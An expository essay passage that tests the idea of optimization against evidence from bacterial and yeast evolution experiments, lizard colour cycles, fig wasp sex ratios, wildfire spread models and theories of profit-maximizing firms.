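All nine populations also improved in both halves of that period, as we would expect if selection works like climbing. The power law has some basis in theory too, since Wiser and co-authors derived it from a model in which useful mutations compete with one another and help less in bacteria that are already fit. But we can't use the curve to predict which traits will change, and individual populations can depart from it. One of the nine had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 and also gained the least afterwards, although it should have had the most room to improve.

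Fitness here means success against a competitor in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations, when grown alone, yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. Someone who took the number of bacteria to be selection's objective would therefore conclude that the populations were getting worse.

Even competitive success has more than one definition. Suppose one evolved population doubles 7 times in a day while the ancestor doubles 6 times, and another doubles 6 times while the ancestor doubles 5.1 times. The first has the larger advantage per day (1 extra doubling against 0.9), but the second has the larger advantage per generation of the ancestor (18% against 17%). Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions against the ancestor using both definitions. The power law fits better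 under either one, though with the per-generation figures it explains only 70% of the variation, against 68% for the other curve. The two definitions rank the populations differently at almost every time point and give different answers for which population is fittest overall. The evidence that fitness keeps rising is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular population is the best optimized.

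### New food and lasting rivals

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it, and the flask became visibly cloudier. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reported that the other eleven populations still could not eat citrate after 80,000 generations. Someone who thought the bacteria were optimizing their use of glucose would not have predicted the change. The objective "leave more descendants" is equally consistent with the population that began eating citrate and the eleven that never did.

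Different types of bacteria often coexisted for a long time in Lenski's experiment, although his group had expected each useful mutation to drive its competitors extinct. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes two types, L and S (for their large and small colonies), that have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving, and no single strain arose that could replace them. In other populations, branches have coexisted for over 10,000 generations, each accumulating its own mutations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* attributes this coexistence to ecological interactions and cites experiments showing that, in one population, each type does better when it is rare.

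Frequency dependence appears even among early mutations. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, 2025) put five mutations that were common early in Lenski's experiment into the ancestor, singly and in pairs, and had the strains compete from starting shares of about 1%, 20%, 80% and 99%. In about 80% of the strain pairs, the size of the advantage depended on the starting share, and it usually shrank as the mutant became more common. In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage as the mutant became more common, so the two strains could coexist.

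Part of the explanation is that bacteria share a limited supply of food. If a mutant grows 10% faster than its ancestor, the glucose runs out about 9% sooner once mutants make up most of the population. The mutant still grows 10% faster, but it has about 9% less time each day to increase its share. This effect can delay a mutant's takeover, and in simulations the frequency dependence that Ascensao and colleagues measured typically delayed it by hundreds of generations. Running out of food sooner can't turn an advantage into a disadvantage, so the pairs in which the sign changed need another explanation. Those pairs are also the ones that don't fit the optimization model well, because neither strain is simply the better one.

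### Yeast that lose to their ancestors

Natural selection can produce a series of strains that are each fitter than the one before, and yet the last can lose to the first. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found this in a yeast population, one of about 600 that their laboratory had grown for 1,000 generations. They isolated strains from generations 0, 335 and 1,000. The middle strain was 3.8% fitter than the first, and the last was 1.2% fitter than the middle one. If these gains had added up, the last strain would have been about 5% fitter than the first. Instead, it often lost to the first, and could win only if it started out common enough.

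The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills yeast lacking the virus, and it protects its own host. The ancestor carried a working copy. By generation 335 the virus had stopped producing the toxin but still gave immunity, and by generation 1,000 it did neither. Yeast didn't need immunity once their neighbours had stopped making the toxin, but they did need it to compete with the ancestor. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the last strain beat it by 4.3%, whatever share of the population each started with.

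The mutated virus from generation 335 gave the yeast no measurable benefit. Such viruses spread because they outcompeted other copies inside the same cells. Selection therefore acted on the yeast and the virus at once, and changes that helped the virus eventually left the yeast vulnerable. About half of the 142 yeast populations that Buskirk and colleagues checked lost some or all of their killing ability, and about 10% also lost immunity. The conditions for a reversal are therefore common, although the researchers demonstrated the whole sequence only once.

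Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, take the result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if we measure fitness against the ancestor, but at each step the winners were fitter than the yeast they were living with. It is a mistake to add up the advantages from each step and treat the sum as the total gain in fitness over the ancestor. Adding them usually works better in bacteria. An earlier study of 21 samples from one of Lenski's populations found no significant departures from additivity, but Ascensao and colleagues found departures of around 20% in either direction in several trios of strains.

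### Bacteria and lizards that go in circles

Three strains of *E. coli* can form a loop in which each beats one of the others. One produces a toxin called colicin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. Producers kill sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria outgrow producers, and sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* confirmed in three media that the sensitive strain grows fastest and the producer slowest.

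In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and co-authors tested what happens when all three strains live together. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, the strains coexisted when bacteria interacted only with their neighbours, but one took over when they interacted more widely. On a surface, the toxin stays near the bacteria that release it, and they can move into the space they have cleared. *Spatial structure* explains that in a well-mixed flask, other strains share the benefit, but only the producers bear the burden of making the toxin. No ranking of the three strains predicts both outcomes. To predict them, we need to know which strain beats which and whether the bacteria are being mixed.

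In the wild side-blotched lizards that Fowler cited, three types of male form a cycle in which each has an advantage over one of the others. Orange-throated males dominate blue ones and hold large territories with many females. Yellow-throated males have no territory and sneak onto other males' land to mate, which works well when the territory is large. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to have an advantage over yellow males. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively published the first study of this cycle in 1996. They tracked how common each colour was from 1990 to 1995 and used field data to estimate how well each did against the others. A model based on these estimates predicted the oscillations. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* later confirmed the basic pattern using records up to 2013 and three experimental populations.

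Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that the colours involve two variants of one gene, not the three that modellers had assumed for decades. Orange males have two copies of one variant. Nearly all blue males and most yellow ones have at least one copy of the other, and they seem to become blue if they get a territory and yellow if they don't. If so, the numbers of blue and yellow males should rise and fall together, and 14 years of surveys support this. The three-variant model correctly described which colour beats which, but wrongly predicted that blue and yellow numbers would tend weakly to move in opposite directions.

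*Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller 2026) reports that a new white-throated form of the European wall lizard has upset one such balance, which had lasted among three older colours for about a million years. Nobody could have predicted this just by studying how those three colours did against one another.

### How long should a dung fly mate?

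Researchers have run many field tests of whether animals behave as if they were maximizing their own fitness, most of them about a single decision. For example, male yellow dung flies look for females at fresh cattle droppings. The biologist Geoff Parker, who recalls the work in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, wanted to know how long a male should mate before leaving to find another female. He irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilized would not hatch, so he could tell whose sperm had been used. On average, the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay. A longer mating gave him a larger share, but each extra minute added less than the one before.

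Parker also estimated that a male's time was worth 0.23 fertilized eggs per minute, so a male should stay as long as another minute would add more than that. If the female is carrying 50 eggs, he should stay when one more minute would raise his share of them from 80% to 81%, which adds half an egg, but go when it would raise his share only from 90% to 90.3%, which adds 0.15 of an egg.

Textbooks usually give the predicted mating time as about 41 minutes and the observed average as about 36. Parker writes only that the observed time was "in the general area predicted". The agreement is still some evidence for the prediction, because the value of time and the effect of mating on paternity came from separate measurements, and Parker didn't adjust them to match how long flies mate. But *A Review of the Natural History and Laboratory Culture Methods* reports that laboratory matings last from 20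 to 50 minutes, a range that a single optimum doesn't explain.

The model also predicts that males should mate for longer if females become harder to find, because a minute of searching is then worth less than 0.23 eggs. The value of a male's time also depends on what other males are doing, so the figure from Parker's population can't be assumed to hold in another.

### Sons and daughters in fig wasps

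A female fig wasp enters a fig, lays her eggs and dies there. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. If she is the only mother, her sons compete only with each other, so she should produce just enough to mate with all her daughters. If there are other mothers, extra sons are more useful because they can mate with those mothers' daughters. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1967 that with n mothers the best proportion of sons is (n − 1) / 2n.

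For two mothers this gives 25% sons. To check it, suppose that each lays 100 eggs and the second mother has 25 sons. The first mother's score is the number of her own daughters plus the number of daughters in the fig, from either mother, that her sons mate with. With 25 sons she scores 75 + 75 = 150. With 15 sons she scores 145, and with 35 about 147, so 25 is her best choice.

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed figures. The table compares them with Hamilton's formula and a later version that allows for inbreeding, assuming every fig has the same number of mothers.

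| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Allowing for inbreeding | Typically observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, or just enough sons | 0%, or just enough sons | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

This is an impressive match for such a simple model, but the wasps don't seem to be adjusting their broods to the number of rivals. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed some mothers from five species after they had been laying for one hour. Between 66% and 70% of those mothers' offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers that lived normally. Mothers tend to lay their sons first. When several share a fig, each lays fewer eggs, so sons make up more of her brood. A wasp that always laid ten sons before any daughters would have 10% sons in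 a brood of 100 and 40% in a brood of 25.

Unusual conditions would show whether a mother follows such a rule or calculates the best ratio, as they did with the lifeguard who entered the water at the same spot out of habit. Suppose an injury causes a lone mother to lay only 25 eggs. Hamilton's formula still predicts very few sons, but the ten-sons rule predicts ten, or 40% of her offspring.

### Adding constraints until the model fits

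An optimality model has to include constraints on what the animal can do, and a biologist whose prediction fails can always propose another constraint. According to *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, for example, a lone mother needs enough sons to mate with her daughters and to chew an exit hole in the fig. This constraint is sensible, but if a researcher observes 10% males and infers that chewing the hole requires 10%, the observation cannot show that the model is wrong. The inbreeding correction gives similar freedom, because it makes the fit in the table slightly worse and someone could try to improve the fit again by adding differences in brood size.

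In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused biologists of replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. John Maynard Smith had already given the usual answer in 1978, which is that biologists use optimality models to test particular assumptions about the constraints and about what selection favours, not to test whether selection optimizes. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but if biologists will change anything in the model except the assumption of optimization, then a good fit is only weak evidence for that assumption.

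The objection is much weaker when researchers measure the constraint separately. For example, they could remove males from figs to find out how many it takes to chew a hole, and then predict the sex ratio from that number. Parker's test is convincing for the same reason.

### When the model works, and what flasks leave out

A stable environment and heritable variation help because they give useful mutations time to appear and spread. It also helps if an organism's success depends little on what others are doing, but the wasps show that this isn't necessary. A mother's best proportion of sons depends on the other mothers in the fig, yet biologists could predict it correctly because the rules of the contest are simple and stay the same across generations. For the lizards, the same kind of analysis predicts that no colour stays best for long. Calling selection an optimizer misleads people when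 they assume that there must be a best type, or that the latest type would beat all the earlier ones.

Laboratory experiments can't show how often these conditions hold in nature. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski explains that the bacteria in the long-term experiment are strictly asexual, have no working viruses or plasmids (small pieces of DNA that can pass between bacteria), and depend on new mutations for all their variation. The experiment can't show what happens when sex breaks up good combinations of genes, and it doesn't include parasites that evolve with their hosts, like the virus in the yeast. A population's food supply, climate and enemies may also all change in nature before it gets near a peak.

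But field studies have the opposite weakness, because nobody can replicate the evolutionary history of a natural population, as *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* points out. Lenski could see that one of his twelve populations evolved to eat citrate, but no one can rerun the history of the side-blotched lizards to see how often three throat colours would appear.

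## Models and records of forest fires

In 2012, under *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair argued for counting forest fires as optimization processes because they consistently lead to burnt forests and may minimize chemical energy. The commenter suggested instead comparing a flame's rate of oxidation with that of an average surface. Fire scientists measure where fires go, how fast they move and how much they burn, so we can check each idea's predictions.

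The first idea predicts that a dry forest with a fire in it will end up burnt. This is often true, but the idea doesn't predict when the forest will burn or which way the fire will spread, and it doesn't cover the many fires that go out while small.

The second description, that a fire minimizes chemical energy, predicts more. Wood and oxygen hold more chemical energy than the carbon dioxide and water they turn into, so a process that minimized chemical energy would leave no wood behind. Real fires leave trunks, charcoal and unburnt patches. Even where a fire passes, its front doesn't burn all the fuel. *ADfiRe* (2026), a model of how heat moves through burning vegetation, slightly underpredicted the heat released in a set of experiments. One possible reason is that the experimenters measured the remaining fuel about an hour after the front had passed, when more of it had smouldered away.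 The weaker claim that fires reduce chemical energy without reaching the minimum fits these observations, but it is also true of a rotting log and doesn't predict where a fire will go next.

Comparing rates of oxidation shows which things are burning, but people can usually see that for themselves. Fire scientists use a related quantity called fireline intensity, the heat that each metre of the fire front releases per second. It helps crews judge how dangerous a fire is, and it doesn't require comparison with an average surface.

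### Why a fire arrives by the fastest route

The speed of a fire's front depends on the type of fuel, its moisture, the wind and the slope. Most operational models calculate this speed with formulas that Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service published in 1972.

Many simulators turn the speeds of a fire's front into a map using a principle that Christiaan Huygens proposed for light in the 17th century. They treat every point on the front as the source of a small new fire. In a steady wind, each small fire grows into roughly an ellipse, stretched downwind, and the outer edge of all the ellipses is the new front.

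A fire that grows in this way spreads along every available route at once. Flames first reach a given tree by the fastest route, and the tree has already burnt by the time flames arrive by a slower one. The time the fire takes to reach the tree is therefore the shortest travel time over all the routes.

Suppose 100 metres of timber lie between a fire and a cabin, and the fire moves through timber at 1 metre a minute. That route takes 100 minutes. A detour through grass is 150 metres long, but the fire moves through grass at 5 metres a minute, so it reaches the cabin that way first, after 30 minutes. If a crew clears a gap in the grass that the fire can't cross, the fire arrives after 100 minutes instead. Clearing only the timber would not delay it.

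The lifeguard's problem also applies to fire, with a strip of grass in place of the beach and timber in place of the sea. If a fire starts on the boundary between them and spreads at the same speeds as in the cabin example, it reaches a tree 40 metres along the boundary and 30 metres into the timber after about 37.4 minutes. The first flames to reach the tree run along the grass and enter the timber about 6 metres before they are level with it.

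Javaloyes, Markvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Fermat's principle and Snell's law for cone structures and applications*, give the same explanation for light. A wavefront spreading from a point sweeps over all paths from that point, so waves can "test" alternative paths. They name wildfires as another application. But light's path only has to make the travel time critical, meaning that a tiny change to the path barely changes the time. Light reflected off a mirror takes longer to reach the eye than light straight from the lamp, but both arrive. A fire can't arrive twice, because the first arrival uses up the fuel, so only the minimum travel time matters for fire.

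### Minimum travel time and geodesics

Finney (2002), in *Fire growth using minimum travel time methods*, used this fact to forecast how fires spread. The method divides a landscape into square cells, each with its own fuel and slope, and connects the corners of the cells with straight lines. It calculates how long a fire would take to cross each cell along each line, then searches for the fastest chain of lines from the ignition point to every corner. Joining the points with the same arrival time gives the fire's perimeter at that time.

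According to *Modeling Fire Growth with MTT*, a help page for the US fire-behaviour program FlamMap, the method is also part of the federal decision-support system for wildfires and of FSim, which simulates many fires to estimate where the risk is highest. The method holds weather and fuel moisture constant. Under those conditions, it should give the same results as FARSITE, a simulator that expands the fire front step by step using Huygens' principle and does not search for the fastest routes.

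Forecasters don't have to think of a fire as minimizing anything, because they can get the same map by simulating the fire's spread forward in time. Finney prefers the search for practical reasons. It is easier to divide among several processors, and it avoids the need to untangle fronts that have crossed or merged.

Mathematicians have developed the comparison with light further. Javaloyes, Pendás-Recondo and Sánchez (2021), in *A general model for wildfire propagation with wind and slope*, use a geometry in which the distance between two points is the time a fire takes to travel between them. The fastest routes are then geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines. Distances in this geometry can depend on direction because fire climbs faster than it descends. Without wind, their formula is:

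speed = a + h (1 + cos δ)

Here a and h depend on the fuel and the conditions, and δ is the angle between the vertical and the ground in the direction of travel. If a is 1 metre per minute and h is 2, the fire moves at 3 metres per minute on flat ground, where δ is 90°. On a 30° slope it moves at 4 metres per minute straight uphill and 2 straight downhill.

*An Approximated Model of Wildfire Propagation on Slope* (2024) uses a theorem that these routes, called geodesics, cross every position of the fire front at right angles, as defined in this geometry. The geodesics also show where routes from different directions will meet. Firefighters care about these places because flames can surround the ground between two routes before the routes join. The survey *On the foundations and applications of Lorentz-Finsler Geometry* (2025) adds that fires are more intense there. Nobody could learn this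 from the claim that fires lead to burnt forests. However, the 2021 model was purely theoretical, and Javaloyes and co-authors wrote that it would need checking against data.

### How well do the models match real fires?

In the largest test, *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, Cardil simulated 1,853 California wildfires from 2019 to 2021 with a program that combines Rothermel's formulas with Finney's method. The program ran automatically on forecast weather, without adjustments to fit individual fires. Cardil compared the simulated average speed of spread during the first few hours with the speed estimated from satellite and aerial detections.

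| Fuel | Average error in speed |
|---|---|
| Shrub | 26% |
| Grass | 38% |
| Grass and shrub | 39% |
| Timber | About 67% |
| All fires | 47% |

The paper concludes that the models are accurate enough to use during the first response to a fire. Cardil works for Technosylva, the company behind the program, but the paper reports the failures clearly. The models usually underestimated speeds in timber, especially when they failed to predict that the fire would climb into the treetops. Fires in timber were the fastest on average, at 0.66 kilometres an hour, or 11 metres a minute. At that speed, a fire would cross the 100 metres of timber in the cabin example in 9 minutes, and it would no longer arrive through the grass. A computer can easily find the fastest route from a given set of speeds, but errors in those speeds can lead it to choose the wrong route.

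Wind causes similar problems. Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues, in *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, tested four simulators on ten past fires and found that none was clearly best. These simulators don't use Finney's method, though two apply Huygens' principle. The team ran three of the four on the 2013 State Mine fire in New South Wales, and all three made the fire spread too fast, probably because the weather forecast was wrong. Changing the wind direction by amounts typical of forecast errors made the simulated fires spread in a wide range of directions.

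Annual forecasts of where fires are likely avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on one afternoon's wind. *Benchmarking performance of annual burn probability modeling against subsequent wildfire activity* compared FSim's maps of California with the fires of 2020 to 2023. Between 57% and 80% of the burned area fell in the fifth of the state that the maps ranked as most likely to burn. We would expect about 20% from a random ranking.

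Close agreement is less impressive when researchers have fitted the model to the same fire. *A Trajectory-Based Mathematical Framework for Wildfire Front Propagation in Heterogeneous Landscapes* (Dehkordi, 2026) applied a geometric model to three days of a 2020 fire in Brazil's Pantanal wetlands. The model's overlap scores with satellite observations were 0.578, 0.571 and 0.467, where 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.578 means that two areas of equal size share about 58% of their ground. Dehkordi also used the observations to set the model's local speeds, and says that this is not an independent test.

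The shortest-route calculation can also fail when strong winds carry embers over rivers and roads, starting new fires well ahead of the front. A model in which fire spreads only between adjacent pieces of ground leaves out those routes. Simulators can include them, but must then predict where the embers will land.

### Burning too soon

If the speeds are right and embers don't matter, the solution to an optimization problem gives the fire's arrival time everywhere. This is as-if maximization. We can measure speeds in small test fires and then predict a fire that hasn't started, so the objective isn't post hoc. But nothing in the fire compares routes. Flames in the timber move at the same speed whether or not flames in the grass are about to overtake them.

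A fire also doesn't delay its spread to reach more fuel later. Suppose a strip of dry grass runs from a fire to a road, with 1,000 hectares of forest on the other side. Flames can't cross the road in the calm morning air, but a strong wind will rise at two in the afternoon and could carry embers over it. A fire that starts at nine burns through the strip in half an hour and goes out without reaching the forest. If it had started at half past one, it would have reached the road as the wind rose and could have spread to the forest.

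The minimum-travel-time model correctly predicts that the morning fire will burn the grass straight away. Something trying to burn as much forest or release as much chemical energy as possible would save the grass until the afternoon. Firefighters take advantage of the fire's immediate spread when they burn off vegetation ahead of a front. The main fire then runs into ground with nothing left to burn, even if advancing more slowly would have given the wind time to change and carry it around the gap.

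The fire therefore behaves as if it minimized its arrival time at each place it reaches, including places where it goes out because it arrived early. People who call fires optimizers usually have a larger goal in mind, such as burning the whole forest, but the arrival times are not evidence of such a goal.

### Does a burning forest tune itself?

Records of many fires show that small fires are common and large ones are rare. The decline is close to a power law, so multiplying the size by ten always divides the number of fires by about the same factor. *Some Properties of Sandpile Models as Prototype of Self-Organized Critical Systems* (2020) reports exponents between 1.3 and 1.5 for various parts of the United States and Australia. With an exponent of 1.3, fires above a given size are about twice as common as fires above ten times that size, and with 1.5 they are about 3.2 times as common.

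Some physicists explain this by self-organized criticality, in which a system can move on its own to a threshold where a small disturbance may set off an event of any size. If forests did this, the forest and its fires together would have a target, even though no single fire does.

The standard example is a model that Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published in 1992. Each square of a grid is either empty or holds a tree. Trees appear at random on empty squares, and much more rarely, lightning strikes a square. If it hits a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The only number that matters is θ, the number of attempts to grow a tree for each lightning strike.

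We can calculate the average fire size from θ and the density of trees. Suppose θ is 1,000 and trees cover 40% of the grid. Between two strikes, about 600 of the 1,000 attempts land on empty squares and produce a tree. For the density to stay the same, a strike must burn about 600 trees on average, counting strikes that hit empty ground as zero.

Early simulations seemed to show that fire sizes approach a power law as θ grows. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger tested this on much larger grids, with up to 65,536 squares on each side and θ up to 256,000. The earlier results held for the smaller values of θ, but the power laws did not persist as θ grew. Earlier researchers had expected the density of trees to level off at about 41%, but it rose above their forecasts. Grassberger guessed that it would eventually reach 59%, the density at which randomly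 placed trees first form a connected cluster across an infinite grid, but no computer could simulate the model close enough to that density to check.

In these simulations, most patches of forest have either far too few trees for a fire to spread or far more than it needs, so the forest as a whole is not at a threshold. The review *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) concludes that the model's steady state is not critical, while *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model* calls the matter open and reports numerical evidence against criticality. Palmieri and Jensen (2017), in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, argue that this lack of criticality may make the model more realistic, since rainfall and brain activity also seem to fluctuate around a critical point without settling on it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes the debate as ongoing, with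 "weak criticality" as one proposed compromise.

The dispute over whether the model forest is critical has limited bearing on optimization, because the forest returns to a steady density after a disturbance either way. It returns because a dense forest has larger fires and a sparse one has more room for new trees. Neither the trees nor the lightning aims at that density, and we learn its value by running the model.

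### Forests arranged to limit losses

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed another explanation for the sizes of fires, which they called highly optimized tolerance. They imagined someone arranging a forest to lose as few trees as possible, with a limited supply of firebreaks and some knowledge of where sparks are likely.

Suppose two districts have the same area, but sparks are eight times as likely in the first. Firebreaks divide each district into square blocks, and a spark burns the whole block it lands in. For a fixed total length of firebreak, the expected loss is lowest when the blocks in the first district are a quarter of the area of those in the second. The loss is then 25% lower than if all the blocks were the same size. Most fires start in the first district and are small, while the rarer fires in the second are four times as large. With many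 districts and a wide range of risks, this arrangement can produce a distribution of fire sizes close to a power law. In the simplest version, the exponent is 1.5.

If the sparks move, so that the second district becomes eight times as risky as the first, the plan's expected loss is about twice what it would be with equal blocks. Carlson and Doyle considered this typical of optimized systems, which withstand the accidents their designers expected but are fragile to others.

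Moritz and co-authors, including Carlson and Doyle, compared this theory with historical fire records and a detailed fire simulation in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), and found that both agreed with it. The theory's exponent of 1.5 is at the top of the range reported for real fires. In Grassberger's simulations, the exponent is about 1.19 over the middle range of sizes, so fires above a given size are only 1.5 times as common as fires above ten times that size. On this comparison, the optimized forest matches real fires better, although *Some Properties of Sandpile Models* describes the Drossel–Schwabl exponents as acceptable in some limit.

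A matching exponent is weak evidence for either theory because different mechanisms can produce similar statistics. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (Aschwanden and Scholkmann, 2025) compares 64 published size distributions from many fields with a third model, based on self-organized criticality, and lists forest fires among the phenomena that fit it. Observing what happens when the pattern of sparks changes would be more informative. Highly optimized tolerance predicts unusually large losses where fires used to be rare, at least until people or vegetation adjust.

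Even if Carlson and Doyle are right, it is the forest or its management that is optimized, not the fire. The objective in their theory is to save trees, the opposite of what Altair proposed for fires, and fire is one of the conditions under which the arrangement has to meet that objective. Nobody laid out most wild forests, so the theory applies to them only if some natural process, such as the evolution of the plants, arranged them.

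Managers of real forests do optimize in this way. Finney (2006), in *A computational method for optimizing fuel treatment locations*, uses minimum travel time to find the main routes fire would take across a landscape, then chooses where thinning or clearing would block them, up to a limit on how much land can be treated. In the cabin example, slowing the fire in the grass from 5 metres a minute to 1.5 delays its arrival from 30 minutes to 100. Slowing it further in the grass doesn't delay it any more unless the managers also treat the timber, because the timber is now just as fast a route.

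### Which obstacles stop a fire?

Fires can get around some obstacles without sensing them. Suppose a firebreak 200 metres long crosses a field of grass where fire moves at 5 metres a minute. A fire starts 50 metres in front of the middle of the break, and a shed stands 50 metres behind it. The fire would reach the shed in 20 minutes if there were no break, but going around the ends takes it about 45. *Existence of spiral strategies for blocking fire spreading* (2025) describes barriers in the same way, by calculating the shortest time in which fire can reach each point without crossing one. If the barrier closes into a ring around the fire before it gets out, the fire has no route to any point outside.

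Real firebreaks can also fail because flames or embers cross them. *Fire Behaviour as a factor in Forest and Rural Fire Suppression*, a guide for New Zealand fire managers, includes charts of the probability that a break of a given width will stop a grass fire of a given intensity, based on experiments in Australia's Northern Territory. A break is more likely to hold if it is wider, the fire is less intense, and there are no trees nearby to supply burning bark.

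Small differences in how easily a fire spreads can determine whether it survives. *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread* (2026) simulates fires on uneven ground and estimates the threshold at which a fire has an even chance of surviving. On smooth terrain, the threshold is 0.410 on a 256 × 256 grid and 0.400 on a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. Nearly all fires die out well below the threshold, and most survive well above it.

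Most real forest fires stay small. The US Forest Service has long reported that its first responders contain about 98% of the wildfires they fight. Crews usually arrive while a fire is small, so this figure doesn't measure how well they would do against a large one. The few fires that escape account for most of the burned area, and they tend to start in hot, dry, windy weather, when flames spread faster than crews can clear a line around them.

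## Whether firms maximize profit: theory, experiments and market data

Unlike a forest fire, a firm contains people who can compare their options before acting. Economists usually go further and assume that the firm as a whole maximizes profit. According to *Post-Profit Antitrust* (2025), courts, enforcers and expert witnesses use this assumption every day to predict the effects of business practices and deals.

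### Factories, firms and markets

A factory's managers can look for the cheapest way to build 200 cars a day, but head office decides whether to build 200. A factory could beat its production target every month and still lose money for its owners if nobody bought the extra cars. The firm chooses the products, the prices and which factories to keep open, and its owners can rank those choices by profit.

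Firms that each maximize their own profit may not maximize their total profit, because no one in the market chooses their combined output. Suppose two quarries sell gravel in a remote town. The price in dollars per tonne is 100 minus the total number of tonnes they sell each day, and a tonne costs $10 to dig. If each quarry digs 30 tonnes, the price is $40 and each earns $900 a day. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so each is maximizing its own profit. But if they dug a total of 45 tonnes, the price would be $55 and they would earn $2,025 together instead of $1,800. Similarly, selection among individuals can lower a population's mean fitness.

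*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes Herbert Simon's story of a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organizations. A market can compare the bids people bring to it, but someone inside a firm first has to work out what to make and how.

The people inside a firm don't all want the same thing. In the US car industry, similar conflicts arise between firms. A manufacturer sells cars to independent dealers at a fixed price, and the dealers choose the markup. A dealer may earn most by selling fewer cars at a high markup, but the manufacturer would prefer more sales, so it pays dealers bonuses for volume.

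A firm can want more profit and still not know which bonuses will get its business partners to produce it. Some behavioural economists recommend paying a bonus in advance and taking it back if the recipient misses the target, since people dislike losing money they already have. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested this at 294 car dealerships, randomly choosing which ones got their sales bonuses in advance. The estimates are imprecise but suggest that paying in advance did substantial harm, possibly because it gave dealers more reason to game the scheme.

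### Results that are good enough

In the 1950s Simon argued that people in organizations seldom look for the best option, because they don't have the time or the information to find it. He called settling on the first acceptable option "satisficing". The standard for what is acceptable tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition. The sales department wants low prices and full warehouses, the production department wants long, steady runs, and the finance department wants little money tied up in inventory. The coalition usually deals with one goal at a time rather than calculating which compromise earns the most, and it looks for improvements mainly when a result falls below target. The firm accumulates slack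 in good years, such as unnecessary staff and generous budgets, and cuts it in bad years, whereas a profit maximizer would cut it in both.

Economists were already arguing about how firms set prices. According to the textbook, a firm should compare the extra revenue from selling one more unit with the extra cost of making it. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, dates the controversy to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead use a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production.

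Such a rule can give the most profitable price for years. The firm in the earlier example sells 100 − 2p units a week at a price of p dollars and pays $10 to make each one. Its most profitable price is $30, at which it sells 40 units. If it also pays $400 a week in rent, the rent spread over 40 units adds $10 to the cost of each, so the full cost is $20. A manager who always adds 50% to the full cost will also charge $30.

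If the rent goes up to $600, a profit maximizer still charges $30, because the rent is the same whatever price it chooses. The manager with the rule calculates a full cost of $25 per unit and charges $37.50. The firm then sells only 25 units, and its weekly earnings before rent fall from $800 to $687.50. Before the rent changed, both methods gave a price of $30, so nobody could have told from the price which one the firm was using.

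### The argument from competition

A defender of profit maximization can accept all of this and reply that competition eliminates the firms whose rules don't work. The usual starting point for this argument is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that "maximize profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of disaster, and the instruction doesn't determine which to choose.

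Alchian thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm will do well after a tax or a wage changes, without assuming that any manager has worked out the right response. By analogy, suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later. If the petrol stations move to another road, the economist can predict the new traffic pattern too, even though no traveller has changed route.

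Firms survive by making some profit, which only requires them to be better than their actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Firms may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We therefore can't conclude that a hundred-year-old company is well run unless we know how many companies started out with it.

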